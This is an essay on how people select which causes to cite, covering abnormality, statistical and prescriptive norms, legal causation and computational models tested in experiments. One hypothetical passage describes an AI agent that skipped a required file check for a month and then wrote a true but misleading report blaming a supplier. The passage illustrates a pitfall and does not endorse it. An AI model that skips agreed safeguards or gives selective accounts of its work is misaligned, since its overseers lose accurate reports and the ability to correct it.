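# How explanations select which causes to cite: abnormality, norms and responsibility

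## Why explanations name some causes and leave out others

Causal selection means singling out one or a few of an event's known causes as the ones worth citing. Almost every explanation involves it, because almost every event has too many causes to list. The standard example is a forest fire started by lightning. The fire needed dry wood and oxygen as much as it needed the lightning, but when asked why the forest burned, people cite the lightning. They treat the wood and oxygen as background conditions, which are factors the outcome needed but explanations usually leave out. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, take this version of the example from the philosopher Ned Hall, and variants appear throughout the philosophy, law and psychology of causation.

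Three questions are easy to confuse here. The first is which factors are causes of the fire. The lightning, the wood and the oxygen are, but the colour of a nearby camper's shirt is not. The second, the question of selection, is which of those causes are worth mentioning. The third is how anyone learned the causal facts, such as that lightning can ignite wood and that wet wood burns badly.

Psychologists first studied how people learn what causes what. According to *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation* (Alicke, Mandel and colleagues, 2015), researchers in the 1960s and 1970s pictured the ordinary person as an "intuitive scientist" who finds causes by comparing cases. Suppose Alice has hurt her roommate Betty's feelings and wonders whether she is at fault. If many other people upset Betty too, and Alice rarely upsets anyone else, she would attribute the hurt to Betty's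 sensitivity. Comparing cases is a sensible way to find out what depends on what, but it doesn't settle which cause to cite for a particular event. Around 1980, researchers turned to the picture of an "intuitive lawyer", who wants to know what brought about this event. If a fire breaks out in an operating room, Alicke and colleagues point out, people want to hear about the lighted cigarette, not the laws relating oxygen to combustion. In experiments on how people select causes, participants usually don't have to learn how the outcome depends on each factor. The researcher tells them, and then asks which factor caused the outcome.

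### The fire as a set of equations

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that fix how each one depends on the others. People use such models to work out what would have happened under a change. For the fire, let L stand for lightning, W for dry wood and O for oxygen, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. These three variables determine a fourth, F, which is 1 if the forest burns:

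F = L × W × O

On the day of the fire, L, W and O were all 1, so F was 1. If L had been 0 and the others unchanged, F would have been 0. The day without lightning is a counterfactual, a way things could have gone but did not. This calculation applies the but-for test, which a factor passes if the outcome would not have happened without it. Lightning passes, and so do dry wood and oxygen, because setting either W or O to 0 also makes F 0.

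Lightning (L) and oxygen (O) play interchangeable roles in the equation, so it cannot explain why people prefer to cite the lightning. Hitchcock and Knobe stress that a model of this kind describes how things depended on one another in a single case and makes no claim about what typically happens. The preference must come from something outside the model. One obvious candidate is that forests always contain oxygen but are seldom struck by lightning.

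The fire has a conjunctive structure, meaning that the outcome needs all of the candidate causes. In a disjunctive structure, any one of them is enough. Suppose that someone had also left a campfire burning, and that either the campfire or the lightning would have set the forest alight without the other. If both were present, the but-for test, taken literally, would count neither as a cause, because removing one would leave the other to start the fire. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward reviews experiments in which rarity made people more likely to pick a factor as the cause in conjunctive cases and less likely to pick it in disjunctive ones.

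Backup causes are also a problem for the but-for test. In an example from Hitchcock and Knobe, Assassin poisons Victim's drink while Backup stands by, ready to do it if Assassin fails to. Victim would have died either way, yet Assassin plainly caused the death and Backup did not. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) explains that English courts keep the but-for test central but allow exceptions for such cases. Philosophers have wanted a full definition of an actual cause, an event that in fact contributed to a particular outcome, whether or not anyone would cite it. That definition is much more complex than the but-for test.

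### Do people keep the two questions apart?

The distinction between being a cause and being worth citing is easy to state, but it is less clear whether people's thinking contains it, and some psychologists think it does not. Woodward quotes a proposal by Morris and colleagues that a single process gives every factor a graded causal rating, with zero for the camper's shirt, a low rating for the oxygen and a high one for the match. On that view, the causes people select are just the factors with the highest ratings.

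Woodward thinks this goes too far, and the best evidence comes from cases with a backup cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw is the cause, and it seems to make no difference whether she throws rocks every day and Billy hardly ever does, or the reverse. Cheng and colleagues tested the idea with simulated collisions and found no effect of how often each object moved. Participants gave the maximum rating to the object that caused the outcome and zero to the one that came too late. In the fire example, by contrast, people rate the lightning above the dry leaves but put neither at the extremes. So at least some causal judgments don't depend on how unusual the candidates were. One set of experiments on colliding objects is limited evidence, though the result fits how people talk about such cases.

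Oxygen is an awkward part of the textbook example. Woodward reports a 1991 finding by Cheng and Novick that people do not regard a factor as a cause at all if it is always present, as opposed to present most of the time. Someone who leaves out the oxygen may therefore be judging what the causes are, not selecting among them. Dry leaves or dry wood make a cleaner case because forests are sometimes wet. Woodward expects most people to agree that the dryness mattered while still citing the lightning, but knows of no published experiment that tests this.

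### The case for treating all causes alike

Philosophers mostly accepted the symmetry of the equation. John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that an effect follows from a whole collection of conditions and that picking one out has no scientific basis. In a passage that Hitchcock and Knobe reproduce, he wrote, "The real cause, is the whole of these antecedents". His favourite example was a stone sinking in water. We can say that it sinks because the earth attracts it, because it is close enough to the earth for the attraction to prevail, or because it is denser than water. Each answer is suitable on some occasion, depending on what the speaker wants to stress. Mill concluded that if any condition can be called "the cause", the label doesn't correspond to any difference in nature.

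David Lewis, whose counterfactual theory dominated the later debate, gave selection only a single paragraph in *Causation* (Lewis 1973). He granted that people pick out the abnormal causes, or those under human control, or those they think good or bad, or "just those we want to talk about", and then wrote: "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." His theory uses a form of the but-for test: one event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without it, and chains of such dependence link causes to their effects. The theory counts every contributing event equally, a position philosophers now call egalitarian. On this view, as Bebb and Beebee put it in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, the flow of electricity to the laptop caused the sending of an email as much as the author's pressing the "send" button did.

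Woodward attributes two claims to Lewis. The modest one is that a theory of what it is to be a cause can ignore which causes people choose to mention. The stronger one is that people's choices follow no pattern worth studying. Lewis's 1973 text supports only the modest claim. He was setting selection aside to address a different question, and in a footnote he even recommends another philosopher's treatment of it. Mill did hold something like the stronger claim, which is the one later work has weakened.

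A complete list of causes is also not much use. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a student who fails a test and wonders how things might have gone differently. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if the earth's gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. All of these may be true, but only the last gives her anything to act on. The causal structure supplies all such counterfactuals without ranking them. Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people select causes because doing so tends to pick out factors that are good places to intervene. If that is right, selection does reflect human interests, as Mill and Lewis said, but people share those interests widely enough to produce a regular pattern.

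### Hart and Honoré's two criteria

The most influential reply to the egalitarians came from the law, in H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). Their interest was practical. Before holding someone liable, courts ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and whether some later event took over as the cause. The but-for test answers the first question. On the second, as Summers documents, British judges have kept appealing to "common sense" and to what "the man in the street" would call the cause, usually without saying what common sense consists of. Hart and Honoré thought it consisted of something definite. In the second edition, quoted by Summers, they wrote that "common sense is not a matter of inexplicable or arbitrary assertions".

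They proposed two criteria. The first is abnormality, meaning that a cause is "something which interferes with or intervenes in the course of events" that would normally follow. The second is choice. They gave special status to "a voluntary human action intended to bring about what in fact happens", even where the action was entirely predictable. In their fire example, an ordinary person would not call oxygen the cause, but would name a short circuit, a dropped cigarette or a lightning strike. If the fire broke out in a laboratory that takes special precautions to keep oxygen out, however, the presence of oxygen would be a good answer. The chemistry is the same in both cases, but oxygen is abnormal only in the laboratory.

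"Normal" can refer to several kinds of norm. A statistical norm is what usually happens, such as there being oxygen in the air. A prescriptive norm is what ought to happen according to a moral, legal or institutional rule, such as a ban on campfires in a dry summer. A functional norm is how a device or organ is supposed to work. This is why people blame a car crash on the failed brakes rather than the running engine, although both were necessary for the crash.

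One complaint from legal scholars, which Summers thinks was fair, is that Hart and Honoré relied only on their own intuitions. Jane Stapleton, a leading critic, calls judicial talk of common sense "an empty slogan". But the critics had no data either. Since the late 1980s, experimental psychologists have collected a great deal of it by giving people short stories and asking what caused the outcome. Some of the earliest studies took their hypotheses directly from Hart and Honoré. Summers concludes that both criteria describe well how ordinary people select causes, but that both need refining.

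Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, offers counterexamples that do not depend on surveys. Many causes are neither abnormal events nor chosen actions. For example, the sun warms a rock, and an elderly man dies of pneumonia, as many elderly people do. The sun example does little to undermine the criteria if they describe which causes people cite, because Lipton concedes that people rarely cite such truisms, assuming the listener already knows them. The pneumonia example is a stronger objection because pneumonia still explains the man's death. A defender could reply that pneumonia was a departure from his condition a month earlier, but then what counts as "normal" depends on what one compares the case with.

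Another of Lipton's cases shows that people can leave an abnormal factor out of an explanation. A driver speeds for a while, slows to an ordinary pace, and then collides with a lorry at an intersection. The speeding was abnormal, and it passes the but-for test, since without it the driver would have reached the intersection at a different moment. Yet nobody would call it the cause, because, Lipton argues, it did not make an accident more likely. Abnormality therefore cannot be the only basis for selecting causes, and a good theory has to explain how it combines with the way the outcome depended on each factor.

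Egalitarians can accept nearly all of this and reply that it concerns only what people say. Omissions make this reply harder to defend. In a case that Woodward takes from Bebb and Beebee, a gardener named Jack fails to water some plants and they die. The plants would have lived if either Jack or the Queen had watered them, so both omissions pass the but-for test. Yet people call Jack's omission a cause and deny that the Queen's was one. If those judgments are true, selection is already part of the ordinary concept of a cause, and Lewis's "nondiscriminatory" concept is a philosophers' concept. Woodward responds by denying that there is a single concept of cause. On this view, people ask different questions about the same causal structure, and only some of those questions are about norms. This seems the most reasonable position, and it leaves room for both Lewis's theory and Hart and Honoré's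 criteria.

### One event, several true answers

Hart and Honoré noticed that the cause people cite can depend on who is asking. In an example that Lipton quotes, an Indian peasant blames a famine on the drought, while the world food authority blames the government's failure to build up reserves. Neither is mistaken about what happened. The peasant takes the government's policy for granted, but the authority doesn't, because it compares India with other countries.

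The same thing can go wrong when an AI agent writes a decision report, which explains to its overseer what it did and why. The overseer is the person who reviews the agent's decisions and can correct them. Suppose an agent runs a company's nightly data jobs, and one night a job wipes out a table of customer records. This happened only because a supplier sent a malformed file and the agent also skipped the step that checks incoming files, as it had every night that month to save time. Compared with the agent's own recent runs, the skipped check is routine and the malformed file is abnormal, so the agent writes, "The table was lost because the supplier sent a malformed file." That is true, and the file passes the but-for test. But the overseer believes the check runs every night, so for them the skipped check is the abnormal event and the one to correct. Although every sentence in the report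 is true, it leads the overseer to complain to the supplier instead.

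## What makes an event count as normal

The agent's skipped file check was routine by the standard of its recent runs but abnormal by the standard its overseer had in mind. Predicting which causes people will cite requires knowing where such standards come from. The best-known answer in psychology is norm theory, proposed in Kahneman and Miller's *Norm Theory* (1986). Its central claim is that people mostly work out what was normal after the event.

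Kahneman and Miller think people often judge how normal an event is after it happens, by what it brings to mind, though people also find events abnormal for violating expectations they already had. An event reminds people of similar events and leads them to imagine how it could have gone differently. It seems abnormal if very different alternatives come easily to mind, and normal if most of what comes to mind resembles it. In one of their examples, a diner tastes the soup and winces, and then a second diner tastes soup from the same tureen and stifles a cry. Even an onlooker who hadn't predicted the cry isn't surprised by it, because it brings the wince to mind.

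The theory also defines a degree of normality for each possible value of an event's feature, such as the time a man leaves work. A time's normality is its availability, meaning how readily it comes to mind, divided by the availability of the most available time. If five o'clock is the most available and four o'clock is a quarter as available, their normalities are 1 and 0.25. Unlike probabilities, normalities don't have to add up to 1, so a few early departures can make four o'clock more normal without making five o'clock less normal.

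### Undoing an accident

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already tested part of this in 1982, in an experiment that Kahneman and Miller report. Participants read that a teenager on drugs drove a truck through a red light and killed Mr Jones, who was driving home from work. In one version, Jones had left at his regular time but taken an unusual route along the shore to enjoy the view. In the other, he had left early to do some chores and driven his regular route. Participants then completed the thought "If only ..." on behalf of his family. Of the answers that mentioned the time or the route, over 80% changed the unusual one back to normal. Changing either one would have kept Jones away from the truck, so the but-for test can't explain the preference.

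Exceptions also affect how much regret people expect someone to feel. Suppose Mr Jones almost never picks up hitch-hikers and Mr Smith often does. Each gives a ride to a man who robs him. Of 138 people, 88% expected Jones to feel the greater regret. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) describes two studies, with 684 participants in total, that successfully replicated this kind of experiment.

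Normality in this sense differs from probability. In another study that Kahneman and Miller describe, participants decided how much compensation a man should receive for severe injuries he suffered during a robbery. They recommended over $100,000 more if he had gone to an unfamiliar shop because his usual one was closed than if he had been in his usual shop. Yet they judged a shooting to be equally unlikely in both shops.

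People also find it easier to imagine improvements than deteriorations. When the psychologist D. Read showed participants two hands of cards and let them change one card to reverse the result, most strengthened the losing hand rather than weakening the winning one, even though strong hands are rarer than weak ones. The alternatives people imagine therefore depend partly on what would be better, not only on what is more frequent.

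### A single scale

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe make this mixture part of their theory of causal selection. They propose that people place events on one scale from normal to abnormal, and that statistical, prescriptive and functional norms all affect where an event falls. When something abnormal happens, people consider how things would have gone if something more normal had happened instead. If the outcome would have been different, they judge the abnormal event to be a cause. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a reviewer who rejects a philosophy paper for using the word "and" more than three times on a page. They would at once wonder what a reviewer with ordinary views would have decided, but not what would have happened if the reviewer had written a pop song about the paper. The reviewer's criterion is both rare and inappropriate, and on this theory both facts count towards judging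 it abnormal.

Hitchcock and Knobe suggest that people combine such different kinds of norm because each is a rough guide to the other. People often choose the best option, so knowing what is best helps to predict what they will do, and an option that many people choose is unlikely to be very bad. Both kinds of norm also help people identify alternatives worth thinking about. People will probably meet frequent situations again, and they usually want to bring about situations in which nobody breaks a rule. The reasoning seems to extend to functional norms, since most hearts and brakes do what they are supposed to do.

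Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, tested whether people's idea of the normal really is a mixture. They gave 92 online participants a list of 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third of the participants estimated the average amount, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest said what amount was normal. These are four of the results:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
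|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television per day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Hours of exercise per week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| Lies told per week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Money cheated on taxes | 604.56 | 136.45 | 636.60 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. By these estimates, the average person watches an abnormal amount of television and gets abnormally little exercise. Judged averages predicted the normal amounts more strongly than judged ideals did, but both had a statistically significant effect.

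The tax figures show that the normal is not simply a compromise between the average and the ideal. For six quantities, the normal value did not fall between the two, and this happened again for three of the six when the researchers repeated the study with more people. In some cases where it did fall between them, it showed almost no influence of the ideal. Participants put the average share of middle-school students who are bullied at 27.59%, the ideal share at 2.31% and the normal share at 27.26%. Bear and Knobe conclude that something beyond the average and the ideal must affect what people call normal.

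A second experiment gives better evidence that learning an ideal changes what people regard as normal. Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and showed each participant a hundred of them for one second apiece, each graded from A to F for how good it was for hunting. They varied whether most of the tools were short or long and, separately, which length earned an A. Some participants then adjusted a slider until the tool on the screen had a normal length, and both the typical length and the best length influenced their answers. Others had to produce an average length, and their answers did not shift towards the best length, so the grades had not simply distorted people's memory of the tools. The effect was modest, since the typical and best lengths together explained only about 15% of the variation in what people called normal. Because the grades measured how well a tool worked,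 the experiment is closer to a test of functional norms than of moral ones.

### Normal compared with what?

An average has to be an average of something, and people can disagree about which cases belong in it. Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick put this choice at the centre of their account, which they published in 1991. As Cheng and Novick (1992), in *Covariation in Natural Causal Induction*, restate it, a question about causes always concerns some set of cases that the speaker has in mind, which they call a focal set. Within that set, people compare how often the effect occurs with the factor and without it:

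ΔP = P(effect | factor present) − P(effect | factor absent)

If ΔP, the difference between the effect's probability with the factor and without it, is noticeably above zero, people regard the factor as a cause of the effect. If ΔP is noticeably below zero, they regard the factor as preventing the effect. When the factor is present in every case in the set, ΔP can't be calculated because there are no cases without the factor to compare. People then treat the factor as a background condition if they know of another set of cases in which it makes a difference. If it makes no difference in any set, they consider it irrelevant.

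This explains why oxygen is a poor answer in a forest and a good one in Hart and Honoré's laboratory. Suppose someone asking about the forest has 100 summer days in mind. Lightning struck on 10 of them and started a fire on 4. Someone asking about the laboratory has in mind 100 runs of a process that always throws off sparks, and that is supposed to take place without oxygen. The seal failed on 5 runs and let oxygen in, and on 4 of those there was a fire. The numbers are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

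| Cases in mind | Factor | Fires with it | Fires without it | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest days | Lightning | 4 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0.40 |
| Forest days | Oxygen | 4 of 100 | no such days | undefined |
| Laboratory runs | Oxygen | 4 of 5 | 0 of 95 | 0.80 |
| Laboratory runs | Sparks | 4 of 100 | no such runs | undefined |

Oxygen is a background condition for the fire in the forest, where lightning is the cause, but it is the cause of the fire in the laboratory, where the sparks are a background condition.

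Two people can also compare the same event with different sets of cases. Kahneman and Miller borrow an example from Hart and Honoré in which a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife says the parsnips caused it, and his doctor says the ulcer did. The wife is comparing today with her husband's other recent days. He had the ulcer on all of them, so it can't explain why today was different. The doctor is comparing him with other people, and the ulcer sets him apart. Kahneman and Miller think they make different comparisons because the wife remembers many days when he was well, while the doctor has seen much less of him.

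Cheng and Novick present their account as a rival to accounts based on rarity. They argue that it doesn't sound odd to say that gravity makes things fall, as it would if causes had to be unusual. They also tested this with stories. In one, a farmer had five cornfields, all with sun and water. Corn matured in the four with fresh soil but not in the fifth, where earlier farming had used up the nutrients. Participants classed the nutrients as the cause and the sun and water as background conditions. In a story about dandelions, only the sunlight varied, and participants classed sunlight as the cause and nutrients as a background condition. Making the varying factor rare instead of common in other versions had no effect on the answers.

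That is good evidence that a factor can be common and still count as a cause. It is weaker evidence that rarity never matters, because only one relevant factor varied in each story, so participants never had to choose between a rare factor and a common one that both made a difference, as participants do in many experiments on causal selection. Norm theory already allows for common causes. Kahneman and Miller require only that a cause not be a "default value", meaning what people assume unless told otherwise. They observed that people explained odd driving by saying the driver was young, elderly or female. None of these was rare, but in 1986 the default driver was a middle-aged man.

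Comparison sets also can't explain the pen experiment by frequency alone. People blame a shortage on the professor who broke the rule about taking pens, not on the assistant who was allowed to take them, although professors and assistants both usually took them. A defender of comparison sets could reply that people compare what happened with days on which everyone follows the rules, but then prescriptive norms still affect the judgment by determining the comparison set.

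### Does one scale hide real differences?

The main objection to a single scale of normality is that it combines things people can and do distinguish. Even "statistical norm" may be too coarse a category. In *Two Types of Typicality*, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) distinguish what a particular agent usually does from what people in general usually do, and argue that the two should affect causal judgments differently. The hitch-hiker story shows why this might matter. Participants associated regret with the ride that was out of character, but when asked who would be criticised more harshly, 77% of them chose Mr Smith, who picked up hitch-hikers all the time. A single normality score for each ride could not explain both answers without some further factor.

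The stagnar experiment shows that ideals affect what people call normal, but the participants who gave an average length had kept track of the average separately. Bear and Knobe admit that people might store the average and the ideal separately and combine them only when judging what is normal. They doubt it, partly because people talk about what is "normal" or "weird" far more often than about what is average. They also cite research by Roberts and colleagues (2016), in which children who heard that the members of a group always eat orange berries inferred that it would be wrong for a member to eat another kind. That inference is easier to understand if the children had learned that orange berries were normal for the group, in a sense that already included some approval.

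Another possibility is that rules matter only because people seldom break them. Sytsma and colleagues attribute a similar suggestion about causal judgments to the philosopher Julia Driver. This idea doesn't fit the stagnar results well, because the best length affected what counted as normal even after allowing for the typical length. However, Bear and Knobe didn't ask about causes in any of their experiments, and they leave it to future research whether causal judgments use the same notion of normality.

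The evidence supports the claim that frequencies and ideals both shape what people call normal, but it doesn't show that the mind combines them into a single stored score of normality. This may not matter much for causal selection. With or without such a score, an act can seem abnormal because it breaks a rule, even if it is common, or because it is rare, even if it is permitted.

### Disagreement without error

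Two competent people can therefore disagree about what was abnormal without either having made a mistake. The stagnar results imply that people will tend to settle on different normal lengths if they see the same tools but learn different grades, or if they learn the same ideal from different collections of tools.

Such disagreements are easy to miss, because a word like "abnormal" doesn't specify what the event is being compared with. In Kahneman and Miller's example, listeners hear that Jim received a long jail term. They will imagine different numbers of years if they have different ideas of what the speaker considers an ordinary term.

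Disagreement about causes can disappear when the question states the comparison. In a 1981 study by Miller, student nurses and graduate nurses explained why they had gone into nursing. The students more often mentioned features of the profession, such as the respect it receives, while the graduates more often mentioned their own qualities, such as liking people. The difference vanished when the question asked why they had chosen nursing "rather than some other profession", or why they had chosen it when most of their friends had not. The two groups apparently agreed about the causes but had interpreted the original question differently.

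## How rarity and causal structure together decide which cause is picked

Even when people agree about what was normal, they don't always pick the rarest factor as the cause, because the choice also depends on how the factors combine to produce the outcome. Ozdemir and Walker, in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, describe an office worker, Cooper, who enjoys his coffee only if it has both sugar and cream. The office kitchen always has sugar but rarely has cream. When there is cream one morning and Cooper enjoys his coffee, adults tend to say that the cream explains it. His colleague Diane enjoys her coffee with either one. If she has both, adults tend to credit the sugar, which would have been enough without the cream.

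Cooper's case shows abnormal inflation, in which people rate the abnormal factor as more of a cause when the outcome needs both factors. Diane's case shows abnormal deflation, in which people rate the abnormal factor as less of a cause when either factor is enough. Two computational models predict both patterns. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe proposed the necessity-sufficiency model in *Normality and actual causal strength* (2017). Quillien and Lucas developed the counterfactual effect size model in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (2023), building on a 2020 proposal by Quillien. Both models rank factors that people already accept as causes, so they don't have to rule out irrelevant factors such as the colour of the camper's shirt.

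### Imagining other ways it could have gone

In both models, people imagine many other ways the event could have gone and use these counterfactual worlds to score each cause. The scores are easy to calculate for a game of chance. Suppose a player draws one ball from each of two boxes. Box A holds one coloured ball and nine black ones, while box C holds nine coloured balls and one black one. The player draws a coloured ball from each box and wins. One version of the game requires two coloured balls to win, and another requires at least one.

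To imagine another round, people consider each box in turn. With probability s, they keep the ball that the player really drew. Otherwise they redraw it from its prior, meaning the odds that held before the draw. Then they apply the rules to see whether the player wins. The chance that an imagined round includes a coloured ball from box A is therefore:

s + (1 − s) × P(A)

Here P(A) is 0.1. If s is 0, people ignore what happened and imagine an ordinary round of the game. If s is 1, every imagined round repeats the real one. At s = 0.5, the chance of A in an imagined round is 0.55. Quillien and Lucas took this procedure from an earlier model by Lucas and Kemp, which predicts how people answer questions such as whether Alice would have lost if she had drawn a black ball. People's answers suggest that they imagine alternatives that are both likely and close to what happened.

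The original necessity-sufficiency model has no s. Icard and colleagues assume that people are more inclined to imagine an event the more normal it is, either because it is frequent or because it follows the rules. A forbidden act can therefore have a low P even if people do it every day. Neither they nor Quillien and Lucas claim to have shown that people draw samples in their heads. Quillien and Lucas use sampling because it is the easiest way to state their theory, and they allow that people might reach the same answers in another way.

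With s = 0, a hundred imagined rounds would on average look like this:

| Ball from box A | Ball from box C | Rounds | Win if the rules require both | Win if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured | Coloured | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Coloured | Black | 1 | No | Yes |
| Black | Coloured | 81 | No | Yes |
| Black | Black | 9 | No | No |

### Two ways to score a cause

The effect size model measures how much changing the cause would change the outcome, on average, across the imagined rounds. In simple cases like this one, where nothing influences both the cause and the outcome, the score equals the correlation between them.

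Take the rules that require both balls. The player wins 9 of the 10 rounds with a coloured ball from box A and none of the other 90. For box C, the player wins 9 of the 90 rounds with a coloured ball and none of the other 10. The differences, 0.9 and 0.1, are the ΔP of Cheng and Novick's account. To turn ΔP into a correlation, one multiplies it by the standard deviation of the cause and divides by the standard deviation of the outcome. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable with probability p is √(p(1 − p)), so the multiplier here is about 1.05 for both boxes. The correlations come to about 0.94 for A and 0.10 for C. In general, when the outcome needs both causes:

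correlation of A with the outcome = √[ P(C)(1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(A)P(C)) ]

A's correlation with winning rises as A becomes rarer and as C becomes more common. The model produces abnormal inflation because this correlation depends on A's own rarity, whereas ΔP for A equals P(C) regardless of how rare A is. When either ball is enough to win, the player loses only if both balls are black, and the two correlations swap to 0.10 for A and 0.94 for C.

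Quillien and Lucas think people score causes this way because doing so picks out causes that would matter in other situations too. No fire can start without oxygen, but oxygen does poorly by this standard because in many situations, such as a day without lightning, its presence would not lead to a fire.

The necessity-sufficiency model combines two questions. Necessity asks whether, in the actual round, the player would have lost without this coloured ball. The answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Sufficiency asks how likely this coloured ball would be to bring about a win if the other box were redrawn. The score for A is:

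(1 − P(A)) × necessity + P(A) × sufficiency

The weights have a simple motivation. People imagine the factor as either absent or present. If they imagine it as absent, they check whether the outcome disappears, which tests necessity. If they imagine it as present, they check whether the outcome follows, which tests sufficiency. Since they usually imagine a rare factor as absent, its score depends mostly on necessity. The full results are:

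| Rules | Cause | Necessity | Sufficiency | Necessity-sufficiency score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Both required | C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Either is enough | A | 0 | 1 | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Either is enough | C | 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.94 |

The scores are so close that an experiment with two causes like these could hardly tell the models apart.

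### Inflation and deflation in experiments

Researchers had known about inflation for decades when Icard and colleagues built their model. Deflation was a new prediction, and they ran two experiments to test it. In the first, each participant read one of four stories about Billy and Suzy. In one story, the two of them enter a room and a motion detector goes off. Suzy is always supposed to be there, but Billy is supposed to be there only in some versions. The detector responds either to two people or to one. In the other stories, the outcome was a collapsed bridge, deleted data or a car that started. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. The second experiment used improbable events instead of broken rules. After exclusions, the experiments had 426 and 370 participants, and the average ratings were:

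| Cause | Outcome needs both causes | Either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Billy follows the rules | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Improbable event | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Expected event | 4.58 | 4.67 |

Both effects appeared in both experiments, though deflation was smaller. Breaking a rule raised Billy's average rating by 2.2 points when the outcome needed both people and lowered it by 0.9 when either person alone was enough. The drop is hard to explain if people call Billy a cause because they blame him, since he did something wrong in both cases.

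The rarity of one cause can also change how people rate another. Icard and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Kominsky and colleagues in which Alex rolls two dice and flips a coin. He wins only if the dice total is high enough and the coin lands heads. He rolls a 12, gets heads and wins. Participants gave the coin less credit if Alex had needed more than 11 than if he had needed more than 2, although the coin flip was the same in both versions. Similarly, when the motion detector needed two people, participants rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy wasn't supposed to be in the room. This effect is called supersession, and both models predict it.

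The models make different predictions when either the dice or the coin is enough to win. The coin's necessity-sufficiency score is then its own probability, 0.5, however hard the roll. The effect size model uses the coin's correlation with winning, which at s = 0 is about 0.12 if the roll is easy and 0.97 if it is hard. Kominsky and colleagues found that the difficulty of the roll made no difference to how people rated the coin, as the necessity-sufficiency model predicts. The effect size model wrongly predicts a difference, and raising s doesn't remove it. At s = 0.73, the value that best fits Quillien and Lucas's own experiments, the correlations are still 0.08 and 0.49.

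However, Morris and colleagues got a different result in 2019, according to Quillien and Lucas. They varied the probabilities of both the event they asked about and the other event. When the outcome needed both events, people gave an event more credit if it was unlikely and the other was likely. When either event was enough, people gave it more credit if it was likely and the other was unlikely. The correlation captures this last effect of the other event's probability, but the necessity-sufficiency score does not. Morris and colleagues tested a finer range of probabilities than the easy and hard rolls of the 2015 study, so their result is probably the better guide, though it leaves the earlier finding unexplained.

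### Billiard balls, future events and an election

Short stories leave a lot to the reader's imagination, and some researchers have looked for the same effects elsewhere. In experiments with colliding billiard balls, Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) found that people's expectations also affect their causal judgments about objects, where there is nobody to blame.

In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (2021), Henne, O'Neill and colleagues asked people about outcomes that hadn't happened yet. Their 275 participants watched videos in which two balls collide and one rolls towards a goal, past a paddle that can redirect it. Before each video, participants learned either that the balls were not supposed to collide or that the paddle was not supposed to do what it was about to do. The video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose what "will cause" it to get there. Across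 the three videos, the odds of choosing a factor were about five times as high when it broke the stated norm.

The effect's odds ratio ranged from 2.7 in one video to 14 in another. In the video with the weakest effect, people mostly chose the paddle's movement even when it was the collision that violated the norm. Henne and colleagues first suspected that the movement stood out because participants had rarely seen the paddle move. After further experiments, they attributed the variation to a preference for recent events, which neither model includes. In a fourth experiment, the effect of norms did not differ when the objects seemed more like agents.

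Quillien and Barlev (2022) studied a real event with many causes by asking people how much each state that Joe Biden won in 2020 caused him to win the presidency. They took the probabilities for the effect size model from election forecasts. Winning a state that Biden was almost certain to win correlates only weakly with winning the presidency, because he wins that state in nearly every imagined election, including elections he loses overall. Quillien and Lucas found that the model predicted people's ratings over a wide range of values of s. The necessity-sufficiency model also fitted much of the earlier data they reanalysed, so they designed new experiments to distinguish the two models.

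### Cases that separate the models

The necessity-sufficiency model can produce abnormal inflation only if the rare event was necessary. Quillien and Lucas therefore built a game in which no single draw was necessary. A player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. Two of the urns hold one coloured ball out of ten, and the other two hold nine out of ten. The player draws four coloured balls, so any one of them could have been black without changing the result.

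At s = 0, the correlation with winning is about 0.62 for a draw from a low-probability urn and 0.13 for a draw from a high-probability one. The necessity-sufficiency score is instead lower for the low-probability draw, at about 0.08 compared with 0.15. The 37 participants' ratings followed the same order as the correlations, averaging 6.45 for low-probability draws and 5.35 for high-probability draws on a scale from 1 to 9.

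In a larger experiment, the effect size model predicted that people would choose the cause of intermediate probability over the rarest and the most common ones. Three urns gave a coloured ball with probability 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, and the player needed two coloured balls to win. In most imagined rounds, the 0.05 urn gives a black ball and the 0.95 urn a coloured one, so the result depends on the middle urn. When the player had drawn three coloured balls, participants gave the middle urn the highest rating, 6.52, against 5.52 for the rarest draw and 5.12 for the most likely one. The necessity-sufficiency model predicts the highest rating for the most likely draw.

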